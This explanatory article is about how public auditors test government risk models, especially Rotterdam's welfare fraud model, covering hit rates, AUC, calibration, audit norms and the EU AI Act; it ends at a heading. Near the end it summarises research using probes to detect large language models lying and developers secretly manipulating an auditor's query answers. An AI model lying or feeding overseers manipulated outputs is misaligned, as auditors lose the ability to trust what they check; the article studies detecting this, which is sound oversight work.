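# Auditing Government Models That Rest on Correlation: How Public Auditors Test Them and What They Cannot Verify

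## What a public auditor has to judge in a model built on correlations

Governments use statistical and machine-learning models to help decide whom to investigate, support, detain or pay. A common kind is the risk model, which scores each person or case on the chance of some outcome, such as an error in a benefit payment or a new offence after release. Staff use the score to choose which cases to examine, or weigh it in a decision. Most risk models rest on correlations. Their developers search past cases for characteristics that went together with the outcome, and a new case scores high if it shares them. Often nobody knows why the characteristics and the outcome go together, and the model can run without that knowledge.

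External auditors normally compare what a public body did with a requirement it had to meet. A model built on correlations is harder to audit this way, because a correlation between, say, a recent house move and a wrong benefit payment is not a requirement and does not follow from one. Auditors can still test a good deal about such a model, but they first have to work out exactly what the public body claims about it.

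### The auditors and their powers

A supreme audit institution is the national body that audits government spending and performance. Genaro-Moya, López-Hernández and Godz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Sector Auditing*, describe its control as external to and independent of the audited body. It reports to the legislature and examines efficiency and effectiveness as well as legality. In some countries, including Spain, France and Morocco, it also has a judicial function and can recover misused money.

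In its yearly accountability audit, the *Verantwoordingsonderzoek* (2026), the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) mainly examines whether policy achieved the desired results, whether ministries are well run, and whether they received, spent and accounted for money according to the rules. A risk model can come up under any of these questions. Beckstrom writes in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* that supreme audit institutions usually examine machine learning in special performance audits, which check whether a policy works and at what cost, or in compliance audits, which check whether a body follows the rules. Many institutions are still at an earlier stage. SAI Israel (2026) announced the end of a parallel audit by 12 institutions, from Albania to Switzerland, that examined how prepared governments are for AI, a broader question than whether a particular model works.

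An inspectorate supervises the organisations in one field, which for the Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate is justice, security, asylum and migration. Its report *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) ("high-risk use of algorithms") examined the risk models of the three Dutch probation organisations, including OxRec, whose software had contained errors since 2018. The inspectors read policy documents and scientific studies, analysed data and interviewed staff. This let them look at how probation officers use a score, which a review of the code alone would not show.

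Data protection authorities get their powers from privacy law. The European Data Protection Board's *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2024) notes that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies to the processing of personal data, not to technologies as such. It would normally not cover a model that scores bridges for maintenance. Where privacy law applies, these authorities can reach firm legal conclusions. Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reported that the Dutch authority had found the tax office's approach, including its use of algorithms to identify potential fraudsters, unlawful and discriminatory.

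Local audit offices audit cities roughly as supreme audit institutions audit states. Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology", 2021) reviewed the model Rotterdam used to select welfare recipients for re-examination. The office could not trace which choices the city had made on ethical questions, and warned that low literacy, one of the variables, could act as a proxy and bias the outcomes. The city accepted all six of its recommendations. The council later asked for a second audit, and Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI* described its verdict as considerably milder.

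Several overseers may examine the same model. When the data protection authority asked Rotterdam for information, the city administration (Gemeente Rotterdam) replied that it had already opened the model to the local audit office and to journalists.

### How a risk model is made

The journalists, from the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, could describe the Rotterdam model in unusual detail because the city gave them the source code and the model file. Rotterdam has about 30,000 welfare recipients and used the model between 2017 and 2021. The consultancy Accenture helped build it.

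Developers start with past cases, which in Rotterdam were people the city had already investigated. Each case has a label, the recorded outcome that the model is trained to predict. Rotterdam's labels were "yes fraud" and "no fraud", but "yes fraud" included unintentional breaches, so a person who had forgotten to report a change could have the same label as someone who had cheated deliberately. Rotterdam also used 315 variables to describe each case, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' own assessments, some of which contained comments on a person's appearance.

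A fitting program then searches for the set of numbers that brings the scores as close as possible to the labels. Those numbers are the fitted weights. Logistic regression, one of the simplest and most common kinds of risk model, shows best what a weight is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the predicted chance of the outcome, the x's are the variables and the b's are the weights. Suppose x₁ is 1 for people who moved house in the past year and 0 for everyone else, and the program gives it a weight of 0.7. Since e to the power 0.7 is about 2, moving house doubles the predicted odds. A recipient's predicted chance of 5% would rise to nearly 10% if the only difference were a recent move.

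Rotterdam's model was more complicated. It consisted of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions about the person (Lighthouse gives the example "Is your gender female?"). The answers led to a value at the end of a branch, and each tree was built to correct the errors of the trees before it. The program then added up the values and scaled the total to a score between 0 and 1. The model therefore had no single weight for age or gender, only a very large number of small values that depended on one another.

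The last component is the threshold, the score above which the agency selects a case. Rotterdam ranked its recipients by score and investigated the highest-scoring ones, about 1,000 a year on average. The municipality agreed the yearly number of re-examinations with the city council, and the model was one of several ways of choosing whom to re-examine. The threshold therefore depended on how many checks the city planned, and a recipient could cross it without any change in her circumstances.

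A score above the threshold does not establish that anything is wrong in a particular case. In a government answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, Rotterdam maintained that the model only estimates, from historical data, the chance that something is wrong with a benefit, and does not detect fraud.

### Legal rules, fitted weights and causes

Compare this with rent allowance. The law sets conditions, and a program checks whether an application meets them. If it does, the money goes out automatically. If it does not, or if the case is unclear, an official takes over. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) included this system. An auditor can take any application, look up the conditions, work out the right answer and compare it with what the program did. The UK's National Audit Office describes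 traditional algorithms as familiar ground for a public auditor, because their basis is usually transparent, whereas with machine learning it is not always certain from outside which decision rules will come out. (Rule-based systems can fail an audit too. Only three of the nine Dutch algorithms met all the basic requirements, and the benefits department that awards the allowance fell short on its general IT controls.)

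The weight of 0.7 for a house move has no such reference. No statute or table specifies that people who move are twice as likely to receive a wrong payment, so the auditor cannot look up the correct number. She can repeat the fit on the same data and get 0.7 again, but this only confirms the arithmetic. Another year's files, or the same files with a few variables added, would probably give a different number. That number would be no more or less right in the sense that a rent allowance decision is right, because the weight records only an association in a particular set of files, not a reason for it.

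A correlation may not reflect anything that the people concerned did. Lighthouse Reports gives a hypothetical example based on Rotterdam's past benefits cases, which came partly from anonymous tips and partly from themed investigations of particular groups. If tips uncovered more breaches than themed investigations, and women were investigated through tips more often than men, the data could link being a woman with breaches even if women and men broke the rules equally often.

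In an invented example, an agency has investigated 1,000 women, 800 after a tip and 200 in themed investigations, and 1,000 men, 200 after a tip and 800 in themed investigations. It found breaches in 40% of the cases that began with a tip and 20% of those from themed investigations, for women and men alike. The files therefore record breaches for 360 women (320 plus 40) and 240 men (80 plus 160). A model without a variable for how each case was selected will give women a higher score, although women and men selected by the same route broke the rules equally often. The whole correlation between sex and breaches comes from how the agency selected its cases.

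A factor that correlates with errors without causing them may still help an agency choose which files to check, as long as the correlation persists. But the agency cannot use it to explain to a recipient what she did to attract a check, or to work out what to change so that fewer errors occur. The correlation can also disappear as soon as the agency changes how it selects cases.

Officials set some weights by judgment instead of estimating them from data. They may believe from experience that a certain kind of household breaks the rules more often, give that characteristic a number of points and add up the points in a spreadsheet. The result has the same parts as a fitted model, including a score and a threshold. AlgorithmWatch's *High-Risk Citizens* quotes a Dutch government definition that covers both kinds of model. It defines a risk model in SyRI, a system for detecting welfare abuse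 and tax fraud, as a collection of sets of related risk indicators that may be combined to assess the risk of unlawful conduct.

Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* reconstructed the "fraudescorekaart", a spreadsheet and script that more than a hundred Dutch municipalities used over two decades to score benefits recipients. Its indicators included working as a taxi driver and living in a low-income neighbourhood. An auditor cannot tell from this list whether anyone counted how many taxi drivers had broken the rules.

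The evidence an auditor needs depends on whether a weight was learned from data or assumed. She can check a learned weight by requesting the past cases and the fitting procedure and repeating the work. An assumed weight rests on somebody's judgement, perhaps recorded in a memo. To test the assumption, she needs outcomes for people with and without the characteristic, which the agency may never have collected. Real systems often mix the two. Rotterdam's model learned from data, but people chose its variables, and the city changed that selection four times. The Algemene Rekenkamer warns that simple algorithms can have consequences for citizens just as large as those of complex ones, so a crude spreadsheet is no less a concern than a machine-learning model.

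### Four claims that need different evidence

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of AI systems to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout their life. A public body that calls its model "tested" may mean only a small part of this, so it helps to separate four claims the body might be making.

An agency may claim that its system computes what the responsible officials approved. To test this, the auditor compares the program with the approved design, if possible through re-performance, which means independently recalculating what the system should have produced. A welfare fraud model used by the municipality of Nissewaard failed on this point. According to a government answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the research organisation TNO concluded that the program gave different outcomes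 for the same input, and that it was hard to check whether the supplier met the requirements. An auditor can recognise the first defect without knowing anything about welfare fraud. Nissewaard stopped using the model.

To check a claim that a model predicts well, the auditor needs recorded outcomes, because even a perfect implementation is not evidence that the predictions are accurate. These outcomes should come from cases that the developers did not use to fit the model. Beckstrom explains that performance figures will most likely be inflated if the same data are used to build and verify a model.

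The body may also claim that the model treats groups lawfully. To support this, it needs figures for each group and a legal argument about whether any difference is sufficiently justified. Good overall prediction is not enough, nor is an intention to test. Rotterdam's code contained a script for checking whether the model flagged some groups disproportionately, but Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* records that the city never ran it, and that France's social security agency CNAF had never audited its own model for bias. An algorithm used by the Dutch student-finance agency DUO contributed to indirect discrimination.

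Finally, an auditor has to judge the claim that using the model improves results. This requires comparing its results with what would have happened otherwise, for example with random checks or the choices of experienced staff. Rekenkamer Rotterdam found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms did better than older methods. The comparison can favour the model. When the Dutch Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm for personal budget applications, the Netherlands Court of Audit noted that this also carried risks, since civil servants had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

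Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. A model may rank cases well and still change nothing, because caseworkers would have picked the same files without it.

### The basic measures, in one invented agency

The main measures of how well a model predicts are based on counts, as an invented example shows. A benefits agency pays 100,000 recipients, and 5,000 of them (5%) have an error in their payment. The model selects 2,000 recipients for a check, and investigators find an error for 300 of them.

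| | Payment error | No payment error | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selected | 300 | 1,700 | 2,000 |
| Not selected | 4,700 | 93,300 | 98,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

The hit rate is the share of selected cases in which investigators find the predicted problem. Here it is 300 out of 2,000, or 15%. The other 1,700 are false alarms, people the agency checks needlessly. The burden on them depends on the type of check. In Rotterdam, some selected recipients only had to show documents such as bank statements, while others received home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes.

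The agency also misses 4,700 of the 5,000 errors. The model's flaws explain only some of these misses, because with 2,000 checks the agency would miss 3,000 errors even if the model were flawless.

Whether 15% is good depends on the comparison. A random selection of 2,000 recipients would contain about 100 errors, so the model finds three times as many errors per check as random selection, even though it is wrong about 85% of the people it selects. Overall accuracy is misleading here because an agency that selected nobody would score 95%, while the model scores 93.6%, sorting 93,600 of the 100,000 recipients correctly (the 300 and the 93,300).

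The hit rate depends on where the threshold lies, while AUC measures the whole ranking. AUC is the chance that a random case with the outcome scores higher than a random case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The two measures can give very different impressions of the same model. Suppose the invented model picks its top 2,000 well but ranks everybody else at random. Its selection includes 300 of the 5,000 people with an error (6%) and 1,700 of the 95,000 without one (about 1.8%). The AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between these percentages, or about 0.52, which is close to guessing even though the model's hit rate is three times that of random selection.

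The conflicting descriptions of the Rotterdam model may refer to different measures. Internal documents describe it as 50% better than random selection. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who reviewed the curve used to calculate its AUC, called it "essentially random guessing". If the city's figure refers to the hit rate, and random checks find a breach in about 21% of recipients, the model would find one in roughly 32%. Each check would then be more likely to find a breach, even if the model ranked recipients poorly overall. About two out of three people selected would still have done nothing wrong, even by a label that counts honest mistakes.

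Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among recipients with a score of 0.15, about 15 in 100 should turn out to have an error. If the 2,000 selected recipients had an average score of 0.40, the model would have predicted 800 errors where investigators found 300. Halving every score would bring the prediction closer to 300 but leave the ranking unchanged, so the hit rate and the AUC would stay the same. Poor calibration is tolerable when an agency only wants to know whom to check first, but it matters much more when someone reads the score as a probability, as a judge might with a risk of reoffending. In Rotterdam's training data, about half the people carried the fraud label, far more than the 21% in a random sample, so nobody should assume without checking that a score of 0.5 from that model means an even chance.

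A real agency, unlike the invented one, sees only the top row of the table, the people it chose to check. It learns about errors among everyone else only if it also checks some of them, preferably at random. Rotterdam's figure of 21% came from such a sample.

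## Finding the systems and choosing the norms

An auditor who wants to draw conclusions about a government's risk models needs a list of them to choose from. Without one, she can examine models that have been in the news or that an agency offers, but she cannot tell whether the others are better or worse. She also has to decide which standards to judge each model against, and many properties have no statutory requirement.

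### Counting the systems

For the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021), auditors asked every ministry for its most important predictive and prescriptive algorithms, those that forecast something or work out what should be done. Almost all the ministries said they kept no central overview. They eventually reported 86 algorithms, 29 of which took decisions automatically. Central government had no uniform definition of an algorithm, so ministries interpreted the request differently. The auditors therefore considered the result adequate rather than comprehensive.

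A wider count of AI systems followed in October 2024 with the Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*. Seventy government organisations reported 433 systems that they were using or had used, of which 167 were experiments and 141 had been terminated. *Netherlands* (Verboeket and van den Brink, 2026), a survey of Dutch law on automated decisions, puts the number in actual use at 120. The organisations said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of their systems. For 35% of the systems in use, nobody knew whether they met expectations, sometimes because nobody had set a goal beforehand.

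Only 5% of the 433 systems, or about 22, were in the government's public Algorithm Register. Many of the systems were experiments or no longer ran, so part of the gap may be less serious. But even if all 22 were among the 120 systems in use, about 98 of those 120, or four out of five, would still be missing from the register.

A sample from the register would also be skewed. Its entries show a risk category and whether the agency carried out an impact assessment, and most come from municipalities. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, has observed that smaller organisations more often lag behind on transparency because they have limited capacity to both use and manage new technology. An auditor who sampled only from the register would therefore tend to miss the organisations least able to manage their models.

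The risk categories in an inventory need checking too. The organisations in the 2024 count classified most of their systems as "minimal risk". Ewout Irrgang, vice-president of the Netherlands Court of Audit, pointed out that the government makes this assessment itself and has an incentive to choose the lowest category, which brings fewer requirements. An auditor who examines only the systems labelled high-risk lets the agency choose her sample. She can guard against this by reclassifying a random sample of the minimal-risk systems. If one in ten were in the wrong category, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified system about 96% of the time (1 minus 0.9 to the power 30).

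The Court of Audit's count of systems in central government is hard to combine with other counts. Three "quick scans" of AI in Dutch public services found 74 applications in 2019, 165 in 2021 and 266 in 2024, according to Verboeket and van den Brink, whose 2026 article still relies on the 2024 figures. Municipalities had 39% of the applications in the scans. The rise probably reflects real growth, but researchers may also have become better at finding applications. Abroad, the parallel audit of AI readiness coordinated by SAI Israel does not give auditors a list to sample from.

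The wording of the auditor's request also matters, because an official asked for a list of "AI systems" might honestly leave out a spreadsheet like the "fraudescorekaart". It would be safer to ask which programs, formulas or spreadsheets affect whom the agency checks, pays or detains. The auditor can then compare the answers with supplier contracts and the register of personal data processing that agencies keep under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). If a scoring model appears in a contract but not in the inventory, the omission is itself an audit finding.

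### Where the norms come from

An audit norm is a stated requirement with which an auditor compares her findings. No general rule sets a minimum hit rate for a fraud model, so auditors have had to assemble norms from several sources. The Dutch framework of 2021 has five parts: governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, IT general controls, and ethics. The privacy norms come mainly from the GDPR. For governance the auditors used COBIT, a standard for managing IT, and for IT controls they used an international security standard and the government's own security baseline. The norms for model and data come from the scientific literature and the practice of machine learning. Meijer-van Leijsen, Verhulst and colleagues recall in *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* that this part was the most difficult to develop, because most of the innovation in algorithms falls within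 it. The auditors wrote no separate questions for ethics but linked principles such as fairness and explainability to questions in the other parts.

The auditors tried the framework on three very different algorithms (a decision tree for checking applications, a system for detecting unusual objects and a facial recognition system for access to buildings) and found that the risks were fairly similar, although officials at three ministries had said that generic norms would not work. For each system, the auditors first establish what the algorithm is for, whether it uses personal data, whether it learns and whether it decides or only advises. They then select only the questions that apply.

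Each audit question addresses a risk. For example, one norm requires developers to keep training data and test data apart. The risk is overfitting, where a model may reproduce peculiarities of the cases it was fitted to and then do worse on new ones. The Netherlands Court of Audit therefore asked whether developers processed training, test and validation data separately. An agency will usually answer with a design document that describes how it divided the files. Better evidence would be the two files, with case numbers, and the code that made the split. The auditor can then match the case numbers, and any case that appears in both files shows that the norm was broken.

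In an invented example, an agency reports that its model selected 200 cases from the test file and that 90 of them (45%) contained an error. The auditor discovers that 80 of the 200 were also in the training file, because the agency had investigated some people twice and split its data by investigation rather than by person. Of those 80 cases, 60 contained an error. Of the 120 cases that were new to the model, 30 did, so the hit rate on new cases is 25%. The agency may have written its design document in good faith. Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025), in *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, likewise want auditors to confirm that test data played no part in training.

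Under the Dutch framework, auditors check whether the agency has a policy on performance targets and whether it uses performance metrics, but the framework does not prescribe a level, so the agency sets its own target. If it aimed for a hit rate of 10% where random checks would find 12%, it could meet the target with a useless model. The framework does not explicitly include a comparison with random selection, but an auditor can add one if she tells the agency beforehand.

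### The joint catalogue and a proposed alternative

The supreme audit institutions of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote a joint catalogue for auditing machine learning. *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, from Norway's audit office, Riksrevisjonen, dates the catalogue to 2020 and its update to 2023. The UK's National Audit Office now presents an edition that Brazil's audit office also helped produce. The catalogue covers a system from data management and model development through evaluation before deployment to change control and monitoring in live use. A helper tool lists the controls auditors should expect and helps them collect evidence.

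The five institutions wrote their original catalogue for machine learning, while the Dutch framework also covers simple rule-based systems. Riksrevisjonen draws on both, which seems sensible when an auditor does not yet know whether she will find a neural network or a spreadsheet.

The catalogue's makers differ somewhat on the skills auditors need. Beckstrom argues that auditors do not necessarily need highly specialised knowledge, because much of the work resembles any project audit, such as checking whether the agency had a clear goal and can maintain the model once the consultants leave. The National Audit Office, in *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, wants auditors to understand common coding languages and model implementations, and to know the basics of cloud services. Both are right, but about different norms, since any auditor can check whether a goal exists, while matching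 training and test files requires someone who can work with the data.

Brand and colleagues propose a framework that covers the whole life of a system and adds guidance for large language models. They criticise the 2024 version of the Dutch framework for not addressing AI's effect on human rights in general. This criticism is only partly fair, because the 2021 version already contained a question about discrimination that refers to the Dutch constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights, although it did not cover other rights as broadly. They would also split "model and data" into two subjects, one for bias and fairness and the other for robustness and safety. This proposal is persuasive, since a model can be robust and still disadvantage a group.

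Brand and colleagues call it crucial to assess the surrounding IT infrastructure, an area where the Dutch framework is strong, but they place this outside the scope of their research. An auditor who used only their framework could miss that a former employee still has access to the model.

### The nine-algorithm audit and the limits of reviewing controls

In 2022, the Netherlands Court of Audit audited nine algorithms at nine organisations. Six of the organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced its algorithm and could not independently verify whether it assessed the quality of passport photographs correctly. Nobody checked the police's Criminality Anticipation System for bias.

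Three of the nine algorithms that the Netherlands Court of Audit examined met all the basic requirements. They are used to judge medical fitness to drive, match traffic fines to number plates and check the regularity of benefit payments. The result is more than four years old. The auditors chose the nine partly for their risk and their impact on citizens, so the result does not show that a third of all Dutch government algorithms would have passed.

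The Court (Algemene Rekenkamer) has audited algorithms every year since, and its report lists the police algorithm iTrechter as part of its 2026 audit of the justice ministry. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen describe how the auditors reach their opinion in *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*. The auditors use documents and interviews to rate each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective. A control is a measure that keeps a risk in check, such as requiring a second person to approve code changes before they are made. If a control is ineffective, the auditors rate the remaining risk as high unless the context or another measure justifies a lower rating. They then conclude whether the use of the algorithm complies with the framework and, if it does not, whether the minister should receive a formal shortcoming or a lighter remark.

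This approach is good at finding neglect, which an auditor can establish without understanding the model's weights. In the 2021 trial, two of the three algorithm owners could not sufficiently prove that they had the IT risks under control. Where an outside company managed the algorithm, officials assumed that the company had proper controls but did not know whether it did.

A review of controls provides much weaker evidence about the model itself. An agency that records its hit rate every month, discusses it and files the minutes has an effective monitoring control, even if the hit rate never rises above that of random selection. Conversely, the documentation for one algorithm in the 2021 trial gave no clarity, yet the officials had a basic understanding of how it worked. A model with missing paperwork may therefore still predict well, although the agency cannot show that it does.

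The Netherlands Court of Audit wrote in 2021 that algorithms were not a black box for its auditors, since they could examine and assess all those they had identified. That is a reasonable claim about governance, but it does not mean the auditors could say why each correlation held or whether it would hold the next year. Brand and colleagues cite a model from Germany's Fraunhofer institute that illustrates the difference. Its lowest level of assurance rests on documents, and a qualified auditor runs technical tests on the system only at the next level.

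### The law as it stands

Dutch law has no general provision on whether public bodies may use algorithms. Verboeket and van den Brink explain that agencies can usually decide for themselves, within the limits of the GDPR, the general principles of good administration and the rules for their sector. An auditor can apply these norms today, whatever technique a model uses.

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* notes that the Act's bans on certain systems have applied to government organisations since February 2025. The high-risk requirements were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. They moved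 the requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as predicting whether someone will reoffend, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation.

Systems that public authorities already use have a longer transition, but Dutch politicians have disagreed about its length. In a May 2025 document from the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, senators quoted the cabinet as giving existing government systems until 31 December 2030, provided that nobody changed them significantly. The senators themselves wrote August 2030, which matches the original Act. It gave public authorities until 2 August 2030 and reserved the December deadline for parts of certain large EU databases. Both the cabinet and the senators treated systems in use before 2 August 2026 as existing ones. That cut-off was tied to the old starting date, so an auditor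 should check the amended text before relying on it.

The transition makes an agency's record of changes legally important. Rotterdam changed the selection of variables in its welfare model four times. An agency making such a change to an existing high-risk model now would have to consider whether the change was significant enough to end the transition early.

### Whether a classical regression counts as AI

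These dates do not matter for a model that is not an AI system. The Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate concluded in February 2026 that OxRec, which probation officers use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is one. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) argue in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* ("What falls under the AI Act?") that this conclusion is less certain than the inspectorate suggested.

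OxRec rests on Cox regression, a method from the 1970s for estimating patients' chances of survival. In its usual form the formula is:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the rate of reoffending at time t among people who have not yet reoffended, and h₀(t) is that rate for someone whose x's are all zero. The x's are characteristics and the b's are weights, as in logistic regression. A weight of 0.7 for a yes-or-no characteristic roughly doubles the rate at every moment, whereas in logistic regression it roughly doubles the odds. People decide which characteristics go into the formula and how they combine, and the program estimates the weights from past cases.

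The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from input how to generate output such as predictions. A system may adapt after deployment but does not have to, so OxRec can qualify even though it stays the same in use. The dispute is about whether OxRec infers. The inspectorate reasoned that it does, because its developers trained it on data about 37,100 Swedish prisoners, labelled with whether and when they reoffended. The relation between characteristics and reoffending came from those data, as in any supervised machine learning. The European Commission's guidelines support this kind of broad reading, and the Commission has told members of the European Parliament that the definition does not explicitly exclude statistical methods.

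There are two main objections to counting OxRec as an AI system under the Act. The first is that the guidelines exempt simple prediction systems, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. Bijlsma and colleagues doubt that this exemption covers OxRec, because no such rule of thumb could approximate its scores. They take the second objection more seriously. In a Cox regression, people fix the structure and the program only estimates the weights, whereas a neural network can learn by itself that, say, young suspects with many convictions form a separate group. One could argue that only the neural network performs inference in the sense of the Act.

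But this line does not separate statistics from machine learning. Naive Bayes, a method common in spam filters, also just estimates weights within a fixed structure, and computer scientists generally call it machine learning. A stricter test would therefore exclude some simple machine learning along with OxRec. Bijlsma and colleagues think this stricter reading is defensible, since the guidelines are not binding and may change.

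They also question where the inspectorate drew its line. It held that three other tools, for assessing sex offenders, were not AI because people had devised their scoring rules. But those tools rest on statistical research as well, and the exemption for rules made by people seems to be meant for things like sorting a database. If OxRec is AI, some of them might be too, at least when a computer does the scoring. (A form that someone fills in on paper is not a "machine-based" system.)

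A broad reading of the definition could cover much of the everyday statistics used in education, finance and medicine, though not all of it would be high-risk. A narrow reading could exclude a score that affects whether a person goes free, even though the Act lists that field as high-risk. The EU's Court of Justice will have to decide.

Until then, an auditor would do well to keep the classification out of her other findings. She can check whether an agency tested its model on new cases, or knows who can change it, without deciding whether Cox regression is AI. She can report an unmet AI Act requirement separately, with the date from which it would apply and the reading of "inference" it depends on.

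## Obtaining access, data and computing power

Once an auditor has chosen her norms, she needs evidence to compare with them. She can ask an agency for documents, for the chance to run cases through the model, or for the model itself and the data behind it. These requests differ a lot in cost and in how strongly agencies resist them, so before asking she should decide which of the agency's four claims to test: that the system computes what the responsible officials approved, that it predicts well, that it treats groups lawfully, or that using it improves results.

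| Request | Claims it can help to test | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents (designs, approvals, test reports) | Computes what officials approved (gives the approved design); treats groups lawfully (gives the agency's justification) | Whether the running program matches the documents |
| Query access (submitting cases and seeing the scores) | Computes what officials approved; treats groups lawfully | Whether high-scoring cases really contain the predicted problem |
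| Case records with scores and outcomes | Predicts well; treats groups lawfully; improves results, if staff or chance selected some of the cases | Outcomes for people nobody investigated |
| Code and version history | Computes what officials approved, and since when | Whether the approved design is any good |
| Parameters (fitted weights and threshold) | Computes what officials approved; treats groups lawfully (shows whether sex, for example, counts directly) | Why a weight has the value it has |
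| Training data | Predicts well (labels, overlap with test cases); treats groups lawfully (selection of past cases) | How the model does on this year's cases |
| Permission to retrain | Predicts well (effect of small changes in the data); treats groups lawfully (effect of dropping a variable) | Whether staff achieve more with the model than without it |

The claim about improved results appears only once in the table because testing it requires records of cases selected without the model, which access to code or weights cannot replace. An agency that has never checked a random sample or let staff choose some of the cases has no such records to provide, even if it cooperates fully.

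An auditor with black-box access can submit inputs and see outputs but cannot see the code, the parameters or the training data. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) found that most audits of public-sector algorithms had to work this way. Such access is much less useful without real case records, because the results depend on the cases the auditor submits. Suppose a model selects everyone who moved house in the past year, which includes 30% of recipients born abroad and 10% of other recipients. If the auditor invents test cases in which half of each group moved, the model will select 50% of both groups and the auditor will miss the difference.

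She should also ask for the scores that the agency stored when it made its decisions, since the model may have changed in the meantime. Verma and colleagues list technical documentation and performance logs among the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but the EU has postponed these requirements, so she cannot rely on them yet. They also report that developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional. If she wants logs for next year's audit, she should therefore ask the agency to start keeping them now.

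### Trading access for data and computing power

Developers are usually most reluctant to give access to a model's internals, so it would help auditors to know whether more data or computing power can make up for limited access. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures this for three audit tasks. In each task, the auditor uses a "probe", a neural network trained to answer the audit question from whatever the auditor can see of the model.

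They varied the probe's access to the audited model, the number of queries (cases the auditor could submit), and the size of the probe, which they used as their measure of computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final answer, such as yes or no. At the second level it also received the raw score behind that answer, and at the third, the model's hidden layers, the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes between input and output.

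The fairness task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups:

gap = | share of group A selected − share of group B selected |

If a model selects 12% of women and 8% of men, the gap is 0.04. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small neural networks on artificial data, each on 5,000 cases with five characteristics, including group membership. To get a wide range of gaps, they rewarded some networks during training for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it. They measured each network's true gap on a separate sample of 10,000 cases.

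For each estimate, the probe received between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group, and the network's responses. The researchers trained it on 1,155 networks labeled with their true gaps and tested it on 253 others. They scored it by its average error, the distance between the estimated and true gaps.

Enlarging the probe from about 500 to 200,000 parameters reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. For probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. More access to the inside of the network reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues' explanation is that the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs.

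Some of the benefit of larger probes probably comes from the experiment's setup. With 100 queries, the probe had to process 5,450 numbers at once, and the smallest probes had room for only one artificial neuron per layer. The published curves also show the best of 64 runs for each combination of resources, which a real auditor could not pick out because she does not know the true gap.

Access mattered more in the other two tasks. In one, the probe had to detect when a developer had secretly returned the model's response to a different case. With only the yes-or-no answer, its AUC stayed at about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. Access to the raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by another 0.06 and the first hidden layer by another 0.05. In the other task, the probes had to detect lies by four large language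 models. Access to one hidden layer raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With full access and the most data, the probes reached an average AUC of 0.99 on the type of lie they had trained on, but only 0.67 on new types.

The main result of the fairness task probably applies to government models too, because it follows from the definition of the gap. Whatever technique a model uses, an auditor who has its decisions for the whole population can compare selection rates without seeing its weights. The numerical results are less likely to apply. No auditor has 1,155 comparable welfare models with known gaps on which to train a probe, and Goyal and colleagues intend their method for researchers in a controlled setting, not for actual audits.

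An auditor of a welfare model will rarely need a probe. With the score and group of each of Rotterdam's 30,000 recipients, she can use any laptop to count how many people in each group the model selects. Refitting a logistic regression on that many cases takes seconds. Computing power could become a constraint if agencies start using large language models to assess cases, but it is a minor expense for the risk models discussed so far.

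The fairness task also doesn't require the data that is hardest to obtain, namely which people really had an error in their payment, because the gap only compares how often a model selects people. Checking a claim that a model predicts well does require that data, and auditors can't get it by running more queries or using a bigger computer.

The lie-detection task has little bearing on a formula that scores benefits recipients. The manipulation task is more relevant, particularly when a supplier runs the auditor's queries and sends back the answers. The auditor then needs some assurance that the answers come from the model in use, and the outputs alone may not provide it.

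### How good the case records have to be

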